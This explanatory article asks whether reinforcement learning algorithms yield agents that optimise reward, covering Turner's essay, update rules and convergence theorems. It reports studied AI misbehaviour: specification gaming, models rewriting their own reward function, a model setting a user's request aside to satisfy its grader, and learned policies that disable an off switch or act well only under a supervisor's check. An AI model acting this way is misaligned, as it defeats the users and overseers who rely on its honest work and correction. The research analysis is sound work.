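# Which reinforcement learning algorithms produce agents that optimise their reward?

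## What does it mean to optimise reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores what happened with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used it to control robots, play Go and the video game Dota, and train language models. Textbooks usually describe the trained system as an agent whose goal is to maximise its reward, but researchers disagree about whether that description is accurate.

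In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce agents that optimise reward. Reward shapes a system during training, he wrote, but the trained system will not "intrinsically and primarily value" it. Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning, replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, most plainly for those that plan. In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which left open how important those methods are in practice. In 2024 a post on the forum LessWrong, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, asked for proofs or experiments showing when an algorithm optimises reward and how narrow the range of algorithms that don't optimise it really is. Seth Herd, who had worked in cognitive neuroscience, answered that smart agents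 will optimise reward, but conceded that his answer was theoretical and the post had asked for an empirical one.

A good part of the quarrel comes from the word "optimise", which the participants use for several different things.

### A robot, a button and a bin

In a simple example from Turner's essay, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin.

At each moment the robot's world is in some *state*: where the robot stands, where the rubbish lies, what the gripper holds. The camera supplies an *observation*, usually only part of the state. The robot then takes an *action*, such as rolling forward or opening the gripper. The rule that picks actions is the *policy*, in modern systems a neural network whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a tutorial, writes it as

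$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t),$$

which means that the policy $\pi$, with parameters $\theta$, draws the action at time $t$ from probabilities that depend on the state at time $t$.

The reward function here is the person with the button: 1 for a press and 0 otherwise. The *return* adds up the rewards over a whole run, or trajectory, $\tau$. Usually a *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

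$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a single press contributes about 0.73 at step 3 and about 0.35 at step 10, so a robot that takes longer to press scores lower. Because both the robot and its surroundings can behave randomly, the usual training objective is the expected return, $J(\pi)$, the average of $R(\tau)$ over the trajectories the policy would produce.

### The algorithm and the policy it produces

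People use the word "agent" for both the learning algorithm and the policy. The learning algorithm uses the button presses to update $\theta$, while the policy uses the camera input to move the arm. Reward affects the updates through the return, but it is not an input to $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)$ unless a designer feeds it in or the robot can see the button. Once training stops, the person can remove the button and the robot will behave as before.

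OpenAI's tutorial remarks that people often say "policy" where they mean "agent", as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." Such wording makes it easy to confuse the training objective with the agent's goal. $J(\pi)$ is the training objective by definition, but the claim that a particular network is trying to do anything about reward has to be checked. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar distinction between the success metric, which is the output of the reward function, and the target states, which are whatever the learned policy leads the agent to pursue. The ambiguity also arises for natural agents. Slides from 2026 by de Font Reaulx, on what reward corresponds to in such agents, describe two opposing demands on reward, that it provide signals for learning and that it be what the agent pursues.

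The labels "model-free" and "model-based" can cause the same confusion. OpenAI's *Part 2: Kinds of RL Algorithms* defines a model as a function that predicts how the state will change and what reward will follow. The robot's model might predict that a can released above the bin will land in it and that the person will then press. Model-based algorithms use a model to look ahead or to generate simulated experience for training. Model-free algorithms don't use one. Among these, policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO adjust the parameters to increase expected return, or an approximation of it. Q-learning estimates the return from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

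These labels describe the training algorithm, not what the trained network contains. A model-free algorithm could produce a network with a good predictive map of the room if such a map helped it earn reward. Some designs deliberately combine the two approaches. OpenAI lists I2A, which builds a planning procedure into the policy as a subroutine and trains the whole policy with an ordinary model-free method. AlphaZero, the game-playing program, searches through possible moves to find a better one than its network would have chosen, then trains the network to imitate it. The network can then propose that move without a search. A commenter on the forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* pointed out that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play Dota and StarCraft, came from model-free training and still seem fairly goal-directed. So knowing that PPO is model-free isn't enough to tell whether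 a given PPO-trained network plans.

### Four senses of "optimise reward"

Someone who says that a system optimises reward may mean any of these:

1. Training on reward: the learning algorithm pushes expected return up.
2. High return: the policy does in fact collect a lot of reward.
3. Reward-sensitivity: with its parameters fixed, the policy changes its behaviour when the reward changes, or when its information about the reward does.
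4. Being a reward optimiser: the policy earns a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task done to the task done without reward.

The last definition is Turner's. He illustrates it with a choice between receiving reward without eating pizza and eating pizza without receiving reward. For the robot, the choice is between a button press with litter still on the floor and a clean floor with no press.

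Training that pushes on expected return can fail to raise it. If the robot has to find the rubbish, grip it, carry it and drop it in the right place before the first press, random fumbling may never produce one, and the algorithm then has nothing to reinforce. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, ran into this problem even on a grid of 25 squares. Only the four squares with dirt mattered for reward, and random exploration gave standard Q-learning too little to learn from within a practical amount of training. Osei added small extra rewards for getting closer to the next objective, in a mathematical form that leaves the best policy unchanged. "Pushes up" also slightly overstates what Q-learning does, because it trains its estimates to be consistent with one another and improves return only indirectly. Some of the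 pressure towards higher return comes from people who rework a set-up until the score rises, a point that one reply to Turner makes in its title, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*.

A policy can also earn a high return without taking reward into account. Suppose the robot bins every piece of rubbish and collects every press. Its owner then freezes the parameters and starts pressing only for rubbish placed in a sack beside the bin. The robot goes on filling the bin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case, in which an agent learned to run rightward through a game level rather than to collect the coin that earned the reward. As long as the coin was at the right-hand end, nobody could have told from the score which of the two the agent had learned.

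Suppose the robot has two bins and a lamp that shows which one earns a button press that day. If the frozen policy goes to whichever bin the lamp indicates, it is reward-sensitive, meaning that new information about reward changes its behaviour immediately, without retraining. It may still fall far short of Turner's test. Even with the button within reach, the robot might roll past it, because it uses the lamp only to choose between two ways of tidying up.

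The four senses do not quite run in order from weakest to strongest. Turner states that a reward optimiser need not represent reward explicitly or search for it, so the test depends only on the system's choices. A robot that kept bumping into the button early in training could develop a fixed habit of pressing it. It would pass the test by choosing the button over a clean floor, but it would also keep pressing after somebody cut the wire, so its policy would be insensitive to reward. The criteria for a prediction in Turner's later essay mostly exclude such cases. They require a system that chooses the reward over the task more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, that developed this tendency through standard training with no instruction to maximise reward, and that tries to influence the reward signal itself.

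### Where search comes in

Run-time search means comparing candidate actions or plans by their predicted results before acting. In model-predictive control, one of the simplest versions OpenAI describes, the robot would use its model to find the best plan for the next several steps, carry out the first step, discard the rest, look at the room again and make a new plan.

Search is a mechanism that can make a policy reward-sensitive, and under some conditions a reward optimiser. It isn't a fifth sense of the phrase. Its effect depends on how it scores the results it predicts. A robot that scores each plan by the presses it expects will switch to the sack as soon as its model registers the new rule. If its model also covers the button, and the score is the press itself, then reaching over and pressing the button will score highly. A robot that scores plans by rubbish in the bin searches just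 as hard, but pressing the button doesn't raise a plan's score.

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* repeats an example that shows why ordinary play may not reveal any of this. Two noughts-and-crosses players make identical moves, but one works them out from the rules with a search algorithm and the other looks them up in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searcher can adapt on its next move, while the table becomes useless. But search isn't necessary for sensitivity either, since a network can learn and apply the rule "go to the lit bin" without lookahead. Turner grants in a footnote that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as an explicit reward-maximiser, would likely optimise reward, and suggests that the key factor in other systems is probably the fraction of the computation that comes from run-time search.

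### Gaming, tampering and seeking

Much of the evidence in this dispute is called "reward hacking", but the term is imprecise. Turner complains that it has covered two quite different behaviours since 2016, and usage is still inconsistent. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats reward hacking as another name for specification gaming and then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. Three narrower terms describe the evidence more precisely.

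*Specification gaming* is getting a high score by an unintended solution, whatever the motive. Osei's cleaning robot is an example. It could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its reward came from a sensor that counted the squares that didn't register as dirty. After 500 rounds of training, the final policy laid two rugs, delivered nothing to the bin, and got a sensor reading of 23 out of a possible 24. Osei writes that such agents optimise exactly the reward signal they receive, which is a fair description of the training. But it leaves open whether this policy would stop laying rugs if the sensor were off. The network's only inputs were the grid, its own position and whether it was carrying dirt.

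According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the unintended solution can come from a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing, as with the rugs, or from glitches in the environment that let the system bypass a reasonably scored task. The first problem calls for a new reward function and the second usually calls for repairs to the environment, though the boundary between them is fuzzy.

*Reward tampering* is changing the reward function, its inputs or its recorded output instead of doing the task. Osei's robot would have been tampering if it had rewired its sensor, but it left the sensor alone. The standard example is a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable environments. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of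 Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts the rate below one per cent and notes that the artificial curriculum may have no natural counterpart. Turner counts 8 cases in 33,000 trials and reads that as support for his claim. He regards the other behaviour seen in language models, such as writing the expected test answers straight into the code, as basically pure specification gaming, which he considers irrelevant to his claim.

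*Reward-seeking* concerns what drives a model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its output, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They exclude the boat-racing agent that circled endlessly and crashed into targets for points instead of finishing the race, since a policy can do that with no notion of a grader. Their example of reward-seeking comes from an intermediate version of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run without safety training. A user asked for an odd number, metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues say they cherry-picked this transcript, so it illustrates the concept but doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs.

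Their definition covers both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means, for instance to avoid modification. Turner's 2022 claim was about the first kind. It is also unclear how he should score the odd-and-even case. The model chose reward over the task, which fits his definition, and his later essay counts choosing actions because they maximise reward as reward optimisation, even without tampering. But the model did not try to tamper with the reward signal itself, so this behaviour would not count under the criteria he wrote for his prediction, however often it occurred.

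## What do the learning algorithms do with reward, and what do convergence theorems guarantee?

Of the four senses of "optimise reward", training on reward is the easiest to check, because an algorithm's update rule specifies how the reward signal is used. High return is harder to check. Convergence theorems give conditions under which repeated updates lead to a policy that collects the most reward any policy could, and the argument over Turner's essay is partly about whether real systems meet those conditions.

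### Five update rules

REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, changes the parameters after an action by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes the chosen action $a$ more probable in state $s$. The learning rate $\eta$ and the return $R$ that followed the action scale the step. If the litter robot drops a can in the bin and gets a button press, the update makes the robot more likely to do the same in similar situations. A return of zero leaves the parameters unchanged, and a negative return makes the action less likely. Many versions subtract a *baseline*, such as the average return, from $R$, so that a return below the baseline makes the action less likely even if the return is positive.

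PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, reuses each batch of recorded actions for several updates and limits how far those updates can move the policy. For each recorded action it takes the ratio $\rho$ of the action's probability under the new parameters to its probability under the old ones, and it tries to raise the average of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big).$$

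Here $\hat{A}$, the advantage estimate, measures how much better the outcome was after the action than expected. The expectation usually comes from a second network, the critic. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making an action with a positive advantage more probable stops increasing the objective once the action is 1.2 times as probable as before. Reward affects the objective only through $\hat{A}$, and engineers can delete the critic after training without changing what the policy does.

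Q-learning keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When an action brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the entry moves part of the way towards a fresh estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Suppose all entries start at 0, with step size $\alpha = 0.5$ and discount $\gamma = 0.9$. The first press raises the entry for releasing a can above the bin to 0.5. Carrying the can to the bin earns no reward, but the next time the robot does it, the entry for carrying rises to about 0.23, because that action leads to a state whose best entry is now 0.5.

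Sarsa replaces the maximum with the entry for the action $a'$ that the robot takes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Sarsa is named after the data it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. It therefore estimates the return from continuing with the current policy, including any random moves the robot makes to explore.

Evolution strategies don't look at individual actions at all. In a common version, the algorithm makes $n$ copies of the parameters, adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ of scale $\sigma$ to each, runs every copy and records its total return $F_i$. It then shifts the parameters towards the noise that went with high returns:

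$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

In all five cases, reward is an input to the update but not to the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) represents the two as separate functions. The distinction is least clear in Q-learning and Sarsa, whose policies choose actions by comparing estimates of return. But those estimates are numbers stored in a table. If the person with the button changes the rule for giving reward, the table stays out of date until new updates correct it.

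### A bandit with two arms

A small calculation shows how this works. A *bandit* is a decision problem with only one state: the policy picks an action, called an arm, collects whatever it pays, and faces the same choice again. Let there be two arms, left and right, and let the policy have a single parameter $\theta$ that sets the probability of pulling left:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

This is a one-parameter *softmax* policy, which turns unbounded scores into probabilities. With learning rate 1 and no baseline, REINFORCE adds $R(1-p)$ to $\theta$ after a left pull and subtracts $Rp$ from it after a right pull.

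The policy starts at $p = 0.5$, and pulling left gives a reward of 1 while pulling right gives 0. Half the time the policy pulls left and $\theta$ rises by 0.5; otherwise $\theta$ doesn't change. The expected change in $\theta$ is 0.25 per step.

If training continues until the policy pulls left 99% of the time and the payoff then moves to the right arm, one right pull would shift $\theta$ by 0.99 towards right. But the policy pulls right only once in a hundred steps on average, so the expected change is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$ per step, roughly 25 times smaller than at the start. On average, the policy takes 100 steps to pull right for the first time and about 165 steps in total before right becomes the more likely pull.

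The slowdown comes from the factor $p(1-p)$, which multiplies the expected change whichever arm gives reward, so a policy this lopsided learns slowly in either direction. A constant baseline wouldn't alter the expected change, but some of that change would then come from unrewarded left pulls.

During those 165 steps, the policy never takes the reward as input. It has a single parameter, $\theta$, which sets the probability of pulling left. If $\theta$ were frozen when the payoff moved, the policy would keep pulling left 99% of the time forever and collect a reward about once in a hundred pulls. However, a recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can respond to such a switch without any update.

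### Convergence of Q-learning

The standard theorems concern *Markov decision processes* (MDPs). In an MDP, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and those probabilities and the reward function stay fixed over time. In the *tabular* case, there are finitely many states and actions, and each state-action pair has its own entry in a table.

Tabular Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal values, at which point choosing the action with the highest value in each state is an optimal policy. This requires bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1, and a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each state-action pair must also have an infinite sum, while their squares have a finite sum. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy this, because together they can correct any initial error but they shrink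 fast enough for the noise to average out.

The proof depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that applying the exact update for a fixed policy to two different value tables reduces the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. The same holds for the exact form of Q-learning's update, which takes a maximum over actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 rounds of exact updates reduce any initial error to less than a tenth of its size, and further rounds converge to the same table whatever the starting values. Q-learning follows a noisy version of this process, updating one entry at a time.

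Researchers have known the result since the early 1990s, but proofs in this area are easy to get wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists published convergence arguments that turned out to have gaps, then gives a proof for Q-learning that the proof checker Lean has verified. The proof assumes that a fixed policy chooses all the actions during learning. That policy may be a poor one, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

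Infinitely many visits is not a practical schedule, and later work has asked how many samples are enough. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, assume a simulator that supplies a fresh sample for every state and action in each round. To get every entry within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, Q-learning then needs on the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

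samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ count the states and actions. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, so looking ten times further ahead costs ten thousand times as many samples. They also construct a problem with four states and two actions on which Q-learning can't beat the fourth power. Methods that first estimate a model of the environment need only the third.

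The bound depends heavily on the step size. With the textbook choice of $1/t$, it grows as $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is about $10^{30}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. A slightly different schedule, $1/(1+(1-\gamma)t)$, gives the fourth-power result.

Without a simulator, the learner sees only the states it visits. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) shows that the number of samples it needs has a bound proportional to $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of time spent on the least-visited pair of state and action. If the learner tries an action once in a million steps, the bound is a thousand times larger than if it tries the action once in a thousand, and it is infinite if the learner never tries the action.

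### Convergence of softmax policy gradient

Policy gradient methods use gradient ascent to increase expected return, but expected return can have flat regions and stationary points away from its maximum, so for a long time nobody knew whether these methods reached the best policy even in small problems. According to the overview *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues showed that they do for a tabular softmax policy with a small enough constant learning rate. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so each update uses the true gradient of expected return instead of an estimate from sampled actions.

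Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, added a rate. Still with exact gradients, the shortfall from the best possible return falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates, and they prove that the plain method can't do better. In a bandit the bound is

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{1}{c^2\, t},$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best arm has at any time during training. That constant can be very small. In one of their examples three arms pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 gets close to the best arm within 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first drifts to the second-best arm and takes more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

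Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show how bad this can get when there are many states. For any discount factor between 0.96 and 1, and a large enough number of states, they construct an MDP on which the method needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed positive constants. The conditions are otherwise generous. No state has more than three actions, training starts from all states equally often, the initial policy is uniform and the gradients are exact. The trouble comes from a chain of states, in which each one takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places earlier. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the next in that sequence takes some 32,000, and the one after that more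 than 5 million.

PPO descends from a variant called the natural policy gradient. When gradients are exact, the number of updates this variant needs doesn't grow with the number of states, so it avoids this problem. But with sampled actions, it can do worse than plain REINFORCE. According to *Small steps no more* (2025), natural policy gradient with a constant learning rate can, with some probability, settle on a poor arm in a bandit and never try another. The paper proves that REINFORCE converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided that no two arms have the same average reward. This is because the factor $1-p$ in REINFORCE's update makes the policy change more slowly as it approaches certainty, so it keeps trying other arms.

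An algorithm that eventually converges can still do badly for a very long time. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a continuous-time approximation of policy gradient with two nearly equal good arms and several bad ones. Unless the learning rate is at most on the order of the square of the gap between the two good arms, the algorithm "picks a winner" between them more or less at random while it is eliminating the bad ones. It can then lose the full gap on each step for a very long time. If the good arms give rewards of 1 and 0.99, the learning rate has to be about 0.0001 or lower to avoid this. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), also by Lattimore, proves that with ordinary discrete steps and a small enough learning rate, the total loss grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the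 number of steps.

### Which conditions hold for large networks?

The coverage condition fails most clearly. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token replies to a single prompt, and no training run samples more than a tiny fraction of them.

Neural networks also violate the tabular assumption, because an update for one prompt changes the responses to many others. This lets networks generalise, but it also means the tabular theorems don't cover them, and Q-learning with a network can diverge when it learns from actions that another policy chose. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result for arbitrary learning rates beyond tables to policies whose scores are a linear function of given features,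 though only for bandits and under conditions on the features.

Exact gradients are never available in practice, because training estimates them from samples. Suitable step sizes are easier to arrange. Whether the environment is stationary varies. The rules of Go don't change, but developers may revise a language model's grader halfway through training. Shrinking step sizes help learning converge in a stationary environment, but they also make it slow to adapt if the environment changes. In a bandit, for example, Q-learning with steps of $1/t$ averages an arm's payoffs. If an arm pays 1 on each of its first 1,000 pulls and then pays nothing, its estimate takes another 1,000 pulls to fall to 0.5.

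In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner objects that the convergence theorems require an agent to try every action, which a capable agent won't do. His example is a hugely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. A procedure such as value iteration would pass the drug's value back from state to state until it reached a person's current location, and the optimal policy would then be to travel to the drug and take it. People mostly don't do this, because they don't try everything, and many avoid the drug because they foresee the addiction. Similarly, an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. Turner expects a capable agent to avoid such exploration, including trying to seize its own reward button, and concludes that the theorems don't apply "even in spirit".

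He seems right on the main point, and Mei and colleagues prove a simple version of it. If training never starts from some state and can't reach it from elsewhere, the gradient for that state is zero, and the method can settle on a policy that is far from optimal there. The argument is weaker for agents that learn in simulators, where a fatal mistake requires only a reset and engineers can force as much exploration as they like. It is also weaker for a bandit, where a softmax policy gives every arm some probability, so REINFORCE can sample all of them without added exploration.

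"Even in spirit" is also too strong. If the robot's MDP includes the button, the robot tries every action in every state often enough, and pressing the button gives more reward than tidying, then Q-learning converges to a policy that presses the button and leaves the litter. By Turner's definition, that policy would be a reward optimiser. His conclusion therefore depends on the robot exploring incompletely or deliberately avoiding the button, not on the update rule steering it away from reward. The theorems don't establish reward-sensitivity, because the converged policy is a fixed list of actions until further updates change it.

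### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Given enough coverage and suitable step sizes, the algorithms discussed so far all approach the same optimal policies, though at different speeds. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found a simple change to the problem that makes the algorithms approach different policies.

They define a *modified-action Markov decision process*, which is an ordinary MDP plus a rule $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that determines which action is executed when the policy is $\pi$ and the state is $s$. The rule could represent a supervisor who overrides dangerous moves, a faulty motor, or damage the agent does to itself. It may depend on the whole policy, including what the policy would do in other states. They then take the objectives behind the standard algorithms and prove which policies satisfy each one:

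- Black-box reward maximisation, the objective of evolution strategies, picks the policy with the highest return given the modifications (Proposition 1).
- The Bellman optimality objective, which Q-learning uses, picks a policy that is optimal for the underlying MDP, as if nobody ever modified an action (Proposition 2).
- Sarsa's objective has two natural extensions. If the next action in the update comes from the policy itself, which they call the virtual version, the result is the same as for Q-learning (Proposition 3).
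- If the next action is the one the environment executed, the empirical version, the values are the true returns under modification (Proposition 4). But the policy still picks its current action as though that action were safe from modification.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa also provably converge to these solutions if every pair is visited infinitely often and, for Sarsa, exploration decreases to zero. Empirical Sarsa converges if a solution exists, but in one three-action example there is no solution.

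In the main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and the environment swaps the choice 10% of the time. In simulation, completing the task gives a reward of 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward function gives 1. In reality, the same actions give 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3.

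Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times on this task, and every run of a given algorithm ended in the same policy. They also used two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which it moves at random.

| Algorithm | Learned policy in the oversight task | Average reward | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
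|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits everywhere | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, exploits everywhere | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation, exploits everywhere | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality, exploits there, completes the task in simulation | 2.7 | Yes | No |

The averages follow from the payoffs and the 10% swaps. An honest policy that chose reality and completed the task would earn 1.8, far more than Q-learning earns after training to convergence. Q-learning does worse because the executed action is "abort" when the supervisor steps in, so the penalty lowers the entry for aborting. The entry for exploiting in reality stays at 3, so the policy keeps choosing an action that is never executed.

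Evolution strategies found the policy that earns the most reward, though they needed orders of magnitude more data. That policy behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in the reward function outside it. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it can safely stop. Yet the policy is only a table of scores for each state and action, with no model of the supervisor and no plan to deceive anyone. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's failure may be preferable, since it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

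Such differences depend on which quantity the algorithm drives towards a solution, and sometimes even on which action the programmer records. If the whisky world reported the action the agent chose instead of the one it stumbled into, Q-learning would treat drunkenness as part of the environment and would not drink. The differences do not arise because Sarsa learns from the policy it is following while Q-learning need not, as an earlier explanation held, since the two versions of Sarsa both learn from the current policy and still behave differently. In an ordinary MDP these differences would not appear, because all these objectives have the same optimal policies. Outside ordinary MDPs, evolution strategies maximise reward but Q-learning does not.

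Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE only briefly, on a bandit with three arms that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, in which the environment tends to execute whichever arms the policy makes least likely. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst arm and received an average reward of 0.55, while Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa favoured the best arm and received −0.46. REINFORCE ended with its probability split almost evenly between the first two arms, for an expected reward of −0.54, the lowest of the five. They leave a full account of its behaviour to future work, and one simple bandit is weak evidence. The update rule partly explains the result, because it estimates the slope of expected return only if the policy itself selected the action. When something else selects it, REINFORCE may not be optimising reward even in the weakest of the four senses.

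## Why might a model-free policy pursue something other than reward?

Convergence theorems describe the policy that training would reach if it tried everything often enough. Real training stops much earlier, when many different policies may earn almost the same reward. Turner (2022) expects training to favour policies that mainly pursue the task, or something that went along with the task, rather than the reward signal. He allows that capable agents will probably also pick up a weaker interest in reward.

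### The argument

Turner's reasoning has four steps:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.
2. Early in training those computations concern the task, because the agent knows nothing about reward.
3. Many features of the world coincide with reward during training, so selection for reward is equally selection for them.
4. An agent that has come to value the task has a reason to keep its values as they are, so it will leave its own reward button alone.

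He illustrates the first two steps with the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought instead, and over time the person would care more about reward for its own sake.

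Turner supposes that when the litter robot first bins a can, its network is processing cans and bins, much as a person might be thinking about the shop. The button press therefore strengthens the robot's tendency to find cans and drop them in bins. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but by then training has already made it pursue litter.

He also concludes that a reward function should not be read as a statement of how good each outcome is. On his view, a designer who rewards binning has chosen a reinforcement schedule, which does not settle what the robot ends up pursuing.

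### What a single update strengthens

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Sam Ringer, 2022) restates the first step in terms of selection. It compares reinforcement learning to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the others. A common comparison is to teaching a dog to sit by giving it biscuits, but in Ringer's version the breeder eventually has a dog that sits on command even though no dog ever got a biscuit. Reward likewise selects a model's parameters without the model receiving anything.

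A small version of REINFORCE shows how this can favour the task. Let the robot drop a can with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3)}},$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if there is a bin below the gripper, $x_2$ is 1 if the wall is blue, and $x_3$ is 1 if the network predicts a button press. After a rewarded drop, with reward and learning rate both 1, each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_i = (1-p)\,x_i.$$

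Suppose the weights start at 0, the room is blue, and the network can't yet predict presses, so $x_3 = 0$. One rewarded drop raises the bin weight and the blue-wall weight to 0.5 each and leaves the press weight at 0. The robot is now more likely to drop a can over a bin. The probability that it drops one on the floor beside a blue wall also rises, from 0.5 to about 0.62. Turner makes a similar point when he asks why we should expect a robot trained in a blue room to end up seeking reward if nobody expects it to end up seeking blue walls.

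The size of a feature also affects how strongly the policy comes to depend on it. If $x_1$ were 2 instead of 1, the first update would be twice as large. The weight multiplies the feature again at the next decision, so the bin's contribution to the score would be four times as large. A policy may therefore come to depend on whichever feature is most prominent in the network, whether or not the designer intended it.

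Ringer's breeding analogy fits evolution strategies better than policy gradients, which make small changes to one network instead of choosing among many. A commenter on *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* objected that a model with a goal close to reward might score very well, but training might not reach it if the models near it in parameter space score badly. A model could also learn the goal "get more reward", because a designer can feed past rewards to the network, and a network can represent things it never observes directly. Ringer therefore goes too far in saying that no learned goal will be "get more reward" and that this should be obvious because the model never observes the reward.

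The example keeps the features fixed, but training a deep network can create new ones. If presses varied in ways that litter didn't explain, a feature that predicted presses would raise the return, and gradient descent might build it gradually. Turner had written that reward reinforces existing computations. In November 2022, for a related reason, he changed this to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. A policy's lack of a reward representation early in training is therefore a reason to expect reward-focused computation to develop late, but doesn't rule such computation out.

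The example also suggests that Turner's 2023 note restricted the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE because the policies they train, unlike a Q-learning policy, don't have to represent reward or return. Turner expects to reach similar conclusions about most model-based algorithms, but his original argument doesn't establish them.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on the third step is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode.

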